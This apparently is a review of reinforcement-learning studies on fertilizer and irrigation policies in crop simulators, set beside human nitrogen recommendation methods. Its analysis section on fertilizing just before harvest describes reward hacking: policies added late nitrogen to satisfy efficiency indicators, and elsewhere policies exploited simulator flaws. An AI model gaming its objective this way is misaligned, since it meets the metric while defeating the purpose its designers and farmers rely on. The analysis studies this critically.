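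| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (mm) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida: production guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Florida: trained on profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Florida: free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Florida: free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | about −14,000 |
| Florida: doubled nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
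| Florida: leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |
| Zaragoza: farmer survey | 250 | 752 | 4 | 10,990 | 712 |
| Zaragoza: trained on profit | 240 | 330 | 0 | 10,477 | 1,103 |

Profit rose by 45 percent in Florida and 55 percent in Zaragoza. Of the 441 dollars gained in Florida, about 301 came from using less water, 126 from using less nitrogen and only 13 from extra grain. In Zaragoza, water savings of 464 dollars exceeded the whole gain, because the policy's yield was lower than the farmers'. In a separate Florida experiment, the researchers trained only the irrigation decisions and kept the guide's nitrogen schedule. Profit reached 1,351 dollars, which achieved more than four fifths of the full improvement.

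The baselines were easy to beat on water. Both irrigate at set intervals regardless of rain, while the policy was trained and tested on the same season. The Florida guide's nitrogen total is also three times the 116 kg in the original 1982 experiment. *AgriManager* (2026), a later benchmark, uses a DSSAT reference schedule with 264 mm of water and the same 116 kg of nitrogen. A fairer test would have included a schedule like this, or a simple rule that skips irrigation after rain.

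The free-nitrogen policy was trained with a reward function that left out the cost of nitrogen. It applied almost 20 tonnes per hectare, equivalent to the maximum daily dose on about 125 days. That much fertilizer would kill a real crop, but in the simulator it had almost no effect on yield, so the policy received no penalty for the excess.

The leaching penalty had less effect than expected from its weight. In Florida, the policy trained with the penalty leached 39 kg, slightly more than the 36 kg leached by the policy trained on profit alone. It also scored lower than the profit-only policy on the reward function it was trained to maximize. Tao and colleagues attribute such results to the network's random starting point. They picked one trained policy for each reward function, so small differences between rows of the table may be due to chance.

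### Copying the policy with fewer measurements

The first policies relied on quantities that no farmer can track, such as each day's nitrate leaching and nitrogen uptake. Tao and colleagues therefore selected 12 variables that a farmer could observe or measure, including growth stage, leaf area, rain, temperature, soil moisture and the fertilizer applied so far. The list is stricter than the one in gym-DSSAT's default nitrogen task, which also includes crop biomass and indexes of water and nitrogen stress.

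Training DQN directly on the 12 variables failed. Whatever settings the researchers tried, it ended up applying no nitrogen and no water. They then used a two-stage method called imitation learning. In the first stage, DQN trains with all 28 variables, as before. The researchers then run this policy in the simulator and record what it does each day. In the second stage, a new network receives only the 12 measurable variables and learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two:

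error = (amount chosen by the new network − amount chosen by the first policy)²

The second network learns from examples rather than from its own trial and error. Its output can be any amount up to the daily maximum, so the researchers round it to the nearest permitted dose. Otherwise it might recommend a little fertilizer every day.

The copies performed about as well as the original policies. In Florida, profit fell from 1,425 to 1,408 dollars, and the copy of the leaching policy matched the original exactly. In Zaragoza, the copies scored slightly higher than the originals.

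This success probably depends largely on the fixed weather. With the same weather in every run, the first policy takes the same actions on the same dates, and a network given the date can reproduce them without data on soil nitrogen. In varied weather, two fields could match on all 12 variables but differ in soil nitrate. The first policy might then treat them differently, while the second could only learn a compromise between the two treatments. *CROPS* (2024) handled missing information differently, by training a language-model policy to fill in variables that the researchers had hidden at random.

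Tao and colleagues also tested the Florida copy with measurement errors, running it 400 times for each kind of error under the same weather. Typical errors in soil moisture did not change the profit, which suggests that the policy made little use of the reading, oddly for one meant to decide when to irrigate. Temperature errors of up to 2 °C cut profit by 14 percent, so it was not simply following a calendar. With errors in several measurements at once, average profit was 1,185 dollars, still above the guide's 984, but the results varied so much (a standard deviation of 422 dollars) that the policy probably did worse than the guide in many runs.

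### PPO and DQN in new weather

Balderas, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management*, trained both algorithms with random weather at the Florida site and tested each policy on 1,000 generated seasons. They used gym-DSSAT's rewards when the program managed only nitrogen or only irrigation, and Tao and colleagues' profit formula when it managed both. Their baseline was the original experiment's schedule, with the irrigation approximated. The table gives average total rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

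| Task | No inputs | Fixed schedule | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 42.5 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 21.2 |
| Irrigation | 8,214 | 12,068 | 12,390 | 10,765 |
| Both (profit, $/ha) | 176 | 692 | 257 | 595 |

On the combined task, which is closest to real farming, the fixed schedule earned about 100 dollars per hectare more than DQN. PPO did badly because it applied nitrogen only in the first few days and never irrigated. On irrigation alone, PPO beat the schedule by a small but clear margin. Its small lead on nitrogen could be chance, because results varied so much between seasons.

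This test was harder than the earlier ones because the weather was new and the baseline used far less nitrogen than the Florida guide. Since both changed at once, the results cannot show how much each contributed. They are also weak evidence of how well either algorithm could do, because Balderas and colleagues used untuned default settings. The conditions also differed somewhat between the two algorithms. DQN could choose only from fixed doses, and it discounted future rewards, while PPO did not. PPO also trained for about 6,400 seasons and DQN for 4,000. The comparison is better evidence that an untuned policy can lose to a sensible schedule than that one algorithm suits crops better.

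### Language models and transformers as policies

In *The New Agronomists*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual small network with DistilBERT, a compact language model. Their system turns each day's variables into short sentences, which DistilBERT converts into a list of numbers. Further layers use these numbers to estimate the Q-values of the same 25 actions. DistilBERT does not give advice in words or look anything up. It may help because it represents the meaning of terms such as rainfall and root depth before training starts.

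The profit gains rose to 49 percent in Florida and 67 percent in Zaragoza, with the same sites, years and baselines as Tao and colleagues used. In Florida, the improvement over the older network was only 39 dollars per hectare. The language-model policy trained with the leaching penalty earned 126 dollars more profit than the one trained on profit itself, so the 39-dollar improvement is well within the variation between training runs. The published table lists 122 kg of nitrogen for the profit policy, which is impossible because the total must be a multiple of the 40 kg dose. The reported profit works out only if the true figure is 160 kg.

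Two years later, in *Transformer-Enhanced Soft Actor-Critic with EV-Aware Reward Shaping for Maize Optimization*, Lim, Goh and colleagues (2026) criticized the practice of testing policies in their training conditions and reporting only the best one. They tested the language-model DQN on 100 unseen seasons at the Florida site. Its average profit was 979 dollars per hectare, a third less than its best training result of 1,464, and individual seasons ranged from 370 to 1,489 dollars.

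Lim and colleagues' own policy combined SAC with the same kind of language-model encoder and averaged 1,145 dollars in the same test. It applied 346 kg of nitrogen per hectare, more than twice as much as the DQN policy and close to the production guide's 360 kg. The reward included a penalty for yields below 10,000 kg per hectare and a bonus for yields above 12,000, which pushed the policy towards heavy fertilizing. When they raised the lower threshold to 11,000 kg, nitrogen use rose to 627 kg and average profit fell to 691 dollars, while yield rose only 3 percent. The reward had no leaching term, and they do not report how much nitrogen leached.

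Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, trained a PPO policy with measurement errors that increased during training. When temperature and rainfall readings were wrong, the policy kept 94 percent of its score, compared with 80 percent for ordinary PPO. Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. For example, it describes three failed training runs out of five as a 23 percent failure rate. It also still uses the 984-dollar Florida baseline.

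None of these policies has managed a real field. Tao and colleagues called their imitation policies "directly deployable in the real world" and planned field experiments with crop scientists at the University of Illinois, but in the version published in 2023 they also described their two case studies as "not for immediate deployment". Later work has matched the simulator more closely to particular farms. Xu adjusted DSSAT to measurements from a cotton farm in Xinjiang, China, after which simulated yields differed from real ones by 5.0 percent in 2023 and 2.7 percent in 2024. That makes the simulator more believable for that farm, but it does not test what would happen if the farmer followed the policy, which may apply fertilizer and water in amounts and on dates that the farm has never tried. In March 2026, Lim and colleagues still listed field experiments as future work.

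## Dutch winter wheat: one simulator, four rewards

Tao and colleagues compared rewards with one trained policy per reward and a single year's weather. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards more carefully on Dutch winter wheat, using the same simulator, ten training runs per reward and tests on 39 years of real weather. The policy trained on money produced the same median profit as standard practice but left more than twice the nitrogen surplus. Under the policy trained to limit nitrogen losses, the grain harvest typically removed more nitrogen than the farm supplied.

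### CropGym and the simulated farm

The study grew out of CropGym, an RL environment for wheat developed at Wageningen University. *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) used a fairly simple crop model and let a PPO policy choose a nitrogen dose each week. In three of four test years, the policy scored higher than the usual Dutch schedule of three 60 kg doses, but four years are too few to settle much. A second version, in 2023, used 16 test years, and its policy did about as well as standard practice. Its main weakness was drought. In two dry years the best choice was to apply nothing, because extra nitrogen would not have paid for itself, but the policy fertilized anyway.

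Baja and colleagues connected CropGym to a newer version of WOFOST that tracks nitrate and ammonium in several layers of soil. They calibrated it to unirrigated winter wheat at Lelystad, using field experiments published in 1991. Each week the policy received 20 variables describing the crop, soil and weather, and chose a nitrogen dose from 0 to 80 kg per hectare in steps of 10. Some of these variables, such as the nitrogen lost from the field, would be very hard to measure on a farm. Each training run covered more than 50,000 simulated seasons with generated weather and varying amounts of nitrogen in the soil at sowing. The tests used the weather from 1983 to 2021.

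The researchers compared the policies with two other schedules. Standard practice applies 220 kg in three doses on the same dates every year. It is a demanding baseline because the total suits this soil and wheat variety. The other is a perfect-foresight schedule, which an optimizer calculates for each year from that year's complete weather. No farmer could follow it, but it gives an idea of the best possible result.

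### The four rewards

The relative-yield reward comes from the first CropGym. Each week it pays for the grain growth that fertilizer has added, and over a season the weekly amounts sum to:

total = yield − yield without fertilizer − 10 × nitrogen applied

The policy cannot change the unfertilized yield, so the best strategy is to add nitrogen as long as one more kilogram produces at least 10 kg of grain.

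The nitrogen-loss reward is the leaching penalty from Tao and colleagues:

total = 0.2 × yield − nitrogen applied − 5 × nitrogen leached

The money reward is the value of the grain minus the cost of the fertilizer, at fixed Dutch prices for 2020:

total = grain price × yield − nitrogen price × nitrogen applied

The fourth reward, which Baja and colleagues designed themselves, targets nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and nitrogen surplus together. It arrives only at harvest:

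total = NUE score × surplus score + yield bonus

NUE score = 1 − (|NUE − 0.7| − 0.2), kept between 0 and 1

surplus score = 1 − (|surplus − 20| − 20) ÷ 100, kept between 0 and 1

The NUE score is 1 between 50 and 90 percent, and drops by 0.1 for every ten percentage points outside that range. The surplus score is 1 between 0 and 40 kg per hectare, and drops by 0.1 for every 10 kg outside that range. The yield bonus, usually between 0 and 1, counts only if both scores are 1. A high-yielding crop can therefore score almost 2 at an NUE of 90 percent but only 0.99 at 91 percent. The NUE range comes from Oenema and colleagues' expert panel, but Baja and colleagues halved the panel's surplus limit from 80 to 40 kg to push the policy towards less pollution.

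### Limits on the number and timing of applications

Farmers will not drive across a field every week to spread a few kilograms of nitrogen, so Baja and colleagues limited the policy to four applications per season, all between the crop's emergence and flowering. They enforced these limits with Lagrangian PPO rather than by making other applications impossible in the simulator. With this method, the policy can break the limits during training, but the penalty for doing so rises until the violations stop.

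The program counts how far each season exceeds the limits and adds a fine to the quantity that PPO tries to minimize:

training loss = ordinary PPO loss + λ × average violations per season

After each batch of seasons, it updates the size of the fine, λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × average violations per season

If the policy averages five violations per season and the step size is 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.05 after every batch until it exceeds the reward gained by breaking the rule. Because the researchers allowed no violations, the penalty can never fall. A second prediction network estimates how many violations are still to come from the current state, which lets the program discourage early decisions that lead to violations later.

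The constraint has an advantage over an ordinary penalty because the designers do not have to guess a weight. Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, had argued for such constraints because yield, leaching and fertilizer have no common unit, so any weights in a combined reward are hard to justify.

The limits on number and timing worked. The limits on NUE (50 to 90 percent) and surplus (0 to 40 kg), which applied to the relative-yield, nitrogen-loss and money policies, did not. The prediction network could not forecast either quantity well, even with full data on nitrogen inputs and outputs. The printed formulas for these two limits also impose the penalty when the result is inside the range, presumably because of a misprint. If the code contained the same error, it would have pushed the policies out of the acceptable ranges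 and made the rewards look worse than they are. However, the relative-yield policy's NUE stayed within the range in all 39 years, which is evidence against an error in the code.

### What each policy did

The table gives medians over all test years and training runs. Nitrogen lost includes both leaching and escape to the air as gas.

| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | NUE | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
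|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 220 | 9,610 | 53 | 78% | 45 | 1,490 |
| Relative yield | 210 | 9,610 | 50 | 79% | 48 | 1,460 |
| Nitrogen loss | 140 | 9,050 | −11 | 107% | 35 | 1,390 |
| Money | 290 | 9,930 | 120 | 61% | 46 | 1,490 |
| NUE | 190 | 9,430 | 27 | 87% | 43 | 1,440 |
| Perfect foresight | 202 | 9,730 | 40 | 83% | 38 | 1,490 |

The money policy applied 70 kg more nitrogen than standard practice, and the nitrogen surplus rose by 68 kg, so almost none of the extra nitrogen ended up in the grain. The median profit was the same. The nitrogen rate varied widely, with a 95 percent interval of 240 to 350 kg for the median, probably because the profit curve is flat.

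However, simulated nitrogen losses rose only from 45 to 46 kg. Baja and colleagues explain that the crop puts some of the surplus into its stems and leaves. The simulation also ends at harvest, so it leaves out the nitrogen that rain washes from the soil the following autumn and winter. The study therefore does not show how much of the 120 kg surplus would reach the groundwater.

The nitrogen-loss policy reduced losses by 10 kg, partly by drawing on nitrogen in the soil. It supplied about 159 kg of nitrogen per hectare, including seed and deposition from the air, while the grain removed about 170 kg. The 95 percent interval for the median surplus runs from −27 to +12 kg, so the soil did not lose nitrogen in every case. The reward does not discourage soil mining, because it deducts one point per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen and nothing for nitrogen taken from the soil's reserves.

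This reward also gives good and bad outcomes nearly the same score. Putting the medians from the table into the formula gives about 1,496 points for the nitrogen-loss policy, 1,483 for the NUE policy and 1,477 for standard practice. These figures are rough, because the table's losses include gases that the reward leaves out. But the scores of a policy that depletes the soil and one that leaves a surplus of 53 kg differ by little more than 1 percent, so small errors in training can matter as much as the designers' intentions.

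The NUE policy, which farm pilots later used, had the lowest positive surplus. It needed 30 kg less fertilizer than standard practice and yielded about 150 kg less grain. Comparing the two year by year, Baja and colleagues found that the NUE policy earned a median of about 10 euros per hectare less, with an interval from 60 euros less to 30 euros more. Its nitrogen losses were 4 kg lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

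Dutch farms may have more to gain than this comparison suggests. Baja and colleagues cite farm records with an average wheat surplus of roughly 78 kg, about 25 kg more than under standard practice in the simulator. Wrong targets have also done harm on real farms without any RL, as human advisers have aimed mainly at the farmer's income. At a 2024 workshop in Lelystad, European fertilizer researchers agreed that current recommendations focus on economic yield and include society's interests mostly where laws or subsidies require it. According to de Haan (2024), in *International Workshop From yield-based to society-based fertilizer recommendations*, older recommendations often err on the high side to avoid any risk of a lower yield.

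### How far the result depends on the price of fertilizer

Baja and colleagues give the grain price as 181.67 euros per 1,000 kg and the fertilizer price as 20.49 euros per "100 kg N fertilizer". If this means 100 kg of pure nitrogen, only 1.1 kg of grain pays for 1 kg of nitrogen. According to *Fertiliser Focus Be careful on the cereal yield curve*, an article from Teagasc, Ireland's farm advisory agency, it takes about 3.5 kg of grain in a normal year and took about 12 kg in 2022.

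The price more likely refers to 100 kg of calcium ammonium nitrate, a common Dutch fertilizer that is only 27 percent nitrogen. Boerenbusiness' *Kunstmestprijzen in rustiger vaarwater*, a Dutch market report, puts this product at about 17.20 euros per 100 kg in late August 2020. An earlier report, Boerenbusiness' *Kunstmestprijs geeft nog geen krimp*, gives 22.55 euros for early April, apparently of the same year. The price of 20.49 euros falls between the two. On this reading, pure nitrogen would cost about 0.76 euros per kg, the value of 4.2 kg of grain.

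This difference matters for the money policy, whose extra 70 kg of nitrogen produced 320 kg more grain than standard practice, or 4.6 kg per extra kilogram of nitrogen. The extra fertilizer returns about four times its cost if 1.1 kg of grain pays for a kilogram of nitrogen, but the farmer roughly breaks even if it takes 4.2 kg.

A table for British growers in AHDB's *How should farmers manage costly nitrogen fertilisers?* helps to estimate how the nitrogen price affects the most profitable rate. Cutting nitrogen by 10 kg from the optimum reduces the yield by 50 kg of grain, and the fourth 10 kg cut reduces it by a further 80 kg. Each extra 10 kg of nitrogen therefore lowers the return on the next kilogram by about 1 kg of grain. If Dutch wheat in WOFOST responds similarly, the most profitable rate is about 290 kg at the lower price and 260 kg at the higher one. The money policy applied 290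 kg, which suggests that the program did use a quarter of the real nitrogen price.

At the likely real price, the money reward would have left a nitrogen surplus of around 90 kg instead of 120, still much more than standard practice leaves. The other 30 kg or so may come from a mistake over units. These figures are approximate because the uncertainty in the median yields is almost as large as the difference between them.

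The same confusion may go back to the first CropGym. Overweg and colleagues wrote that a penalty of about 1 kg of grain per kilogram of fertilizer would match a Dutch farmer's costs, because wheat and fertilizer prices were similar. But the simulator counts only the nitrogen in the fertilizer, which costs more per kilogram than the fertilizer itself. The relative-yield reward, with its penalty of 10, therefore prices nitrogen at a little over twice its likely market cost. This works like a steep pollution charge, and it kept the policy close to standard practice.

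### Fertilizing just before harvest

Baja and colleagues' early experiments produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The policies withheld nitrogen for most of the season, then applied it shortly before harvest, when the crop could no longer use it.

The formula for NUE makes it worthwhile to add nitrogen just before harvest. Suppose that a wheat crop receives 80 kg of nitrogen in total and removes 140 kg in the grain. Its NUE is 175 percent and its surplus is −60 kg, so the NUE score is 0.15, the surplus score is 0.4 and the reward is 0.06. If the policy adds another 80 kg a few days before harvest, the grain stays the same but the nitrogen supply doubles to 160 kg. NUE falls to 87.5 percent and the surplus rises to 20 kg, both within the target range, and the reward rises to 1 plus the yield bonus.

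By these measures, the late fertilizer has replaced nitrogen that the crop took from the soil, but much of it would probably dissolve and wash away after harvest, before the next crop could take it up. The farmer would have paid for 80 kg of nitrogen to improve an indicator. NUE and surplus compare only the season's total nitrogen input with the nitrogen in the grain, so they don't show whether the fertilizer fed the crop or arrived too late.

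The ban on applications after flowering closed this loophole, but only because the researchers happened to notice it and knew that fertilizing at harvest makes no sense. In an interview with Food Ingredients First, Baja said that the practices CropGym finds depend on the objective its designers set, and called the model "a tool to compare options". That is a more modest role than telling a farmer what to do, and it leaves a person to reject any option that looks absurd.

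### Where the NUE policy fell short

The NUE policy's result fell in the soil-mining range in 10 of the 39 test years. Standard practice and the relative-yield policy had no such years. A reward designed to prevent soil mining therefore led to more years at risk of it than a simple penalty on fertilizer did. The range starts at 90 percent, though, so not all 10 years represent actual depletion.

The narrow target explains much of this. In a typical year, the policy supplied about 209 kg of nitrogen, including 190 kg of fertilizer, and the grain removed about 182 kg. With that harvest, the policy had to apply between roughly 183 and 203 kg of fertilizer to keep NUE below 90 percent and the surplus below 40 kg, and it could choose only multiples of 10. At 190 kg, NUE exceeded 90 percent in a good year if the grain removed 7 kg more.

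The perfect-foresight schedule had a median nitrogen surplus of 39.9 kg, just under the 40 kg limit, on every soil that Baja and colleagues tried. More nitrogen kept raising the yield, so the optimizer used as much as the rules allowed. Halving the expert panel's original limit of 80 kg was therefore one of the most important decisions in the study. Under the original limit, the optimizer would probably have applied more.

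In 2020, very heavy rain on the day of flowering stopped the crop from taking up nitrogen, and the grain contained only about 140 kg of it. The NUE policy had already applied its 190 kg, leaving a surplus of roughly 70 kg. The policy had no weather forecast, but most of the fertilizer goes on weeks before flowering, and forecasts are weak that far ahead.

Coarse, sandy soil was a more serious problem, because farmers who have it would face the problem every year. The policy had trained on a single medium-textured soil.

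| Coarse soil | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 220 | 8,540 | 78 | 101 | 1,300 |
| NUE policy | 190 | 7,730 | 55 | 96 | 1,190 |
| Perfect foresight | 181 | 8,570 | 40 | 59 | 1,310 |

The NUE policy earned 110 euros per hectare less than standard practice and still missed its surplus target. The perfect-foresight schedule used even less fertilizer, yet it matched the yield of standard practice and lost about 40 percent less nitrogen. The NUE policy's problem was therefore probably the timing of its fertilizer more than the amount. A grower on sandy land who followed its advice would have earned less for a small environmental gain.

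The policy's median total was 190 kg in every condition tested: normal, fine and coarse soil, and soil with very little or a lot of nitrogen at sowing. A steady total was reasonable across different levels of starting nitrogen, because most of a large starting supply leached away before the wheat could use it. Nitrogen losses under the policy rose from 12 kg on the poorest soil to 73 kg on the richest. But the steady total suggests that the policy had mainly learned a good rate for one place. Baja and colleagues proposed training on many soils and giving the policy a memory of earlier weeks.

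### What a single season leaves out

Every test season at Lelystad began with the same 70 kg of nitrate in the soil, whatever the previous crop had removed. The nitrogen-loss policy could therefore draw on the soil's reserves every year without reducing later harvests. On a real farm, doing so would leave less nitrate for the next crop.

Turchetta and colleagues built CyclesGym to study such effects. Its simulator, Cycles, carries soil nitrogen and carbon over from one year to the next. They trained PPO policies to fertilize maize in central Pennsylvania over one, two or five years. The reward was the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. They then ran the policy trained on single years for two and five consecutive years. The table gives average profit in dollars per hectare per year.

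| Policy | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over the full period | 2,050 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Trained on single years | 2,050 | 1,930 | 1,740 |
| Learned calendar | 2,040 | 2,010 | 1,990 |
| Schedule supplied with Cycles | 1,870 | 1,660 | 1,560 |
| No nitrogen | 740 | 470 | 380 |

Over five years, the policy trained on single years earned 290 dollars per hectare per year less than the one trained over the full period. If its first year went as well as in the one-year test, its profit in the other four averaged only about 1,660 dollars. Nitrogen depletion may explain the gap. Without fertilizer, average profit halves over five years as the maize uses up the nitrogen that was in the soil at the start. A policy trained on single years can rely on that nitrogen and is not rewarded for leaving any behind. This policy had also never trained on a field depleted by its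 own earlier decisions, which may have contributed.

Training over several years makes the policy account for damage that later reduces the farm's own income, but pollution that affects other people still doesn't lower its reward. In Turchetta and colleagues' experiments, the reward ignored leaching, and many of the learned policies applied substantially more nitrogen than the recommended schedules. They suggest that the recommended schedules earned less partly because the people who wrote them had also considered environmental standards. A longer horizon would discourage the nitrogen-loss policy from depleting the soil, but it would not necessarily reduce the money policy's nitrogen surplus.

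The learned calendar in the table is a policy that receives only the date, the years remaining and the nitrogen applied so far. Over five years, it beat the schedule supplied with Cycles by 430 dollars, while the policy with full information beat it by 470. Most of the improvement thus came from a more profitable fixed plan, and very little from responding to the weather or the crop. When the researchers charged 50 dollars per hectare for each application and tested on later years, the calendar did better than the full policy, by 1,970 dollars to 1,870. A farmer could follow such a calendar without sensors or software.

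Planning crop rotations requires looking even further ahead. In another experiment, the policy chose each spring for nearly two decades whether to plant maize or soybeans, and in which week, without any fertilizer. The policies learned to grow mostly soybeans, which get nitrogen from the air, with an occasional year of maize. In later years at the same site, this earned an average of 1,290 dollars per hectare, against 1,270 for a fixed rotation of two soybean crops and one maize crop. At a second site over a longer period, the fixed rotation earned more, 1,190 dollars against 1,130, and the worst of five training runs earned 740.

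*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) has since extended multi-year training to WOFOST, with 23 annual crops, two perennial crops and several farms at once. More years also give a policy more opportunities to exploit errors in the simulator. In Cycles, the rotation policies usually planted soybeans around the beginning of April, because a longer season gave a higher yield. Frost can kill a crop sown that early, but no crop in the simulations died of it, and Turchetta and colleagues suspect that Cycles underestimates damage from cold.

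## The yield-goal nitrogen rule and efficient irrigation in Kansas

Advice can aim at the wrong target even without machine learning. For about three decades, US universities told maize growers to set their nitrogen rate by the yield they expected, so some rich soils got too much fertilizer and some poor ones too little. In western Kansas, public programs helped irrigators buy nozzles that lose less water, and two economists estimated that farmers pumped more groundwater as a result.

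### A nitrogen rate based on expected yield

Under the yield-goal rule, a farmer estimates the coming maize yield in bushels per acre and applies about 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel (about 21 kg per tonne of grain), with a deduction if the previous crop was soybeans. The American soil scientist George Stanford introduced the method in papers published in 1966 and 1973. In Ohio, the recommendation was 1.21 pounds per bushel from the 1970s until 2005, according to Ohio State University Extension.

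The evidence for the rule was weak. According to *The Origins, Implications, and Consequences of Yield-Based Nitrogen Fertilizer Management* (2019), Stanford used very little data, left some out for questionable reasons and made statistical errors. The rule still seemed sensible because bigger crops contain more nitrogen, and it gave a nitrogen rate for every field without expensive trials.

The rule also does not properly account for nitrogen from the soil. Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations*, compared 30 trials on the prairie soils of northern and central Illinois with 30 in the south of the state. All 60 trials grew maize after soybeans.

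| | Northern and central Illinois | Southern Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Yield (t/ha) | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Nitrogen needed (kg/ha) | 149 | 174 |
| Nitrogen under the rule (kg/ha) | about 222 | about 151 |
| Error (kg/ha) | about +73 | about −22 |

The prairie soils grew the bigger crop with less fertilizer. They contain more organic matter, which releases nitrogen as it decays, and soils rich in organic matter often hold more water. Weather that suits the crop also tends to speed up the decay, so high yields often coincide with a large supply of nitrogen from the soil. Across 284 trials in central Illinois, the economically optimal nitrogen rate ranged from 47 to 309 kg per hectare and did not correlate with the yield at that rate.

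Thorburn, Biggs and Puntel (2024), in *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum*, simulated two field experiments that had run for 5 and 16 consecutive years and concluded that even an accurate yield forecast would be of little use for setting the nitrogen rate, because nitrogen losses and crop uptake vary too much. A better predictor of how much nitrogen a crop needs is the difference between its maximum yield and its yield without fertilizer, which *Delta yield predicts nitrogen fertilizer requirements for corn in US production systems* tested on 486 trials. But a farmer knows neither yield in advance.

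Researchers had been publishing evidence against yield-based rules since the mid-1990s, but the 2019 review of the rule's origins found that nearly all the nitrogen software then sold to farmers used yield-based formulas.

### Maximum return to nitrogen

In the mid-2000s, university agronomists in the Corn Belt began to replace the rule with a method called maximum return to nitrogen (MRTN), which seven states now use. It finds the single rate that would have earned farmers the most on average across many trials in their region. For each trial, the agronomists fit a curve to the yields and calculate the return at every nitrogen rate:

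return = grain price × (yield − yield without nitrogen) − nitrogen price × nitrogen applied

They then average the returns from all the trials and recommend the nitrogen rate with the highest average. An RL program trained on profit is optimized for much the same thing, but MRTN uses real trials and covers only one decision, the season's total nitrogen for a whole region.

Unlike the old rule, MRTN accounts for prices. In central Illinois, with maize at 5 dollars a bushel, the recommended rate falls from 203 to 158 kg per hectare when the price of nitrogen rises from 0.50 to 1.25 dollars per pound. UW–Madison Extension's *Four Ways to Efficiently Manage Nitrogen When Costs are High* reports that fertilizer prices rose about 30 percent between fall 2025 and April 2026.

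The method's main weakness is that it gives one number for very different fields. At the lower nitrogen price, 78 of the 284 trials needed more than the recommended 203 kg, and 206 needed less. The average optimum was 188 kg, but a few trials with a very large response to nitrogen pull the recommendation upward. According to an article from Science Societies, which publishes for US agronomy and soil science associations, all fixed rates supply too much nitrogen in dry years and too little in wet ones. Nafziger and colleagues thought agronomists might get better at spotting fields that need extra nitrogen in time to act, but that progress would be slow.

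MRTN also counts only the farmer's profit. Nafziger and colleagues tried an "eco-adjusted" version, which doubled the price of any nitrogen beyond each trial's optimum. The recommended rate fell by 15 kg per hectare. The calculated return fell by about 20 dollars, partly because the extra charge was subtracted from it. They did not claim to know how large the charge should be.

### Extra nitrogen as insurance

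Palmero and colleagues estimate that cutting nitrogen by 12 to 16 percent, which barely affects Corn Belt yields, would reduce leaching by 13 percent and nitrous oxide emissions by 10 percent. They value the cleaner air and water at 230 to 530 million dollars, although Purdue University's press release on the study, *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production* (2026), gives an upper figure of 350 million.

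Science Societies reports that substantial nitrate leaches from fields even when growers apply nitrogen at the economically optimal rate, especially on sandy soils. The nitrate threatens drinking water and contributes to the summer "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, an area with too little oxygen for marine life.

In the Illinois trials, the yield-goal rule wasted 73 kg of nitrogen per hectare on prairie soils. At 0.50 dollars per pound, this would cost the farmer about 80 dollars per hectare. Palmero and colleagues' estimates imply leaching damage of roughly 1.40 dollars per kilogram applied, so the same nitrogen would cost other people about 100 dollars per hectare. *The true costs of corn* (2023), a summary of research by Andrew Goodkind and colleagues, reports that the health and environmental costs of Midwestern maize exceed its profits. Two changes in management would make profits exceed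 these costs for the region as a whole. In some counties the costs would still be higher, and retiring land from maize might be the best option there.

Farmers have reasons for applying extra nitrogen. Ignacio Ciampitti, who co-led the study with Palmero, told Purdue that they need high yields to pay their bills. Too little nitrogen noticeably reduces the harvest, while too much does little visible harm to maize. A moderate excess also costs little because the profit curve is flat. *Potential Farm-Level Economic Impact of Incorporating Environmental Costs Into Nitrogen Decision Making* (Banger, Nasielski and colleagues, 2020) describes the same flat curve for Canadian maize.

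However, insuring fully against a nitrogen shortage is expensive. Nafziger and colleagues calculated that a central Illinois farmer would need almost 270 kg of nitrogen per hectare to have a 95 percent chance of applying enough. With nitrogen at 1 dollar per pound, that is about 99 kg per hectare above the MRTN rate. The extra fertilizer costs 217 dollars per hectare and produces grain worth 88 dollars on average, a loss of about 130 dollars.

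Palmero and Ciampitti want incentives such as insurance schemes to help farmers take the risk of using less nitrogen. These would work best if risk were the reason farmers apply extra. Australian evidence that nitrogen makes profit slightly more variable casts some doubt on that explanation, but farmers who fear a shortage may still respond to a guarantee.

### Soil carbon at low and high rates

Too little nitrogen can also harm the soil. *Maximum soil organic carbon storage in Midwest U.S. cropping systems* reports measurements from four Iowa sites, where researchers applied nitrogen at fixed rates of 0 to 269 kg per hectare for 14 to 16 years and sampled the top 15 cm of soil at the beginning and end.

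Where maize grew every year, plots without nitrogen lost 0.15 tonnes of soil carbon per hectare per year. Soil carbon held steady when nitrogen was applied at about 36 percent of the rate that maximized yield. The gain peaked at 0.11 tonnes near the yield-maximizing rate and declined slightly above it. Below that rate, more nitrogen produces more stalks, leaves and roots, which add carbon to the soil. Above it, the crop stops responding, and the leftover nitrogen can help microbes break down organic matter faster. This may explain why earlier studies reported gains, losses and no effect, since they compared different ranges of nitrogen rates.

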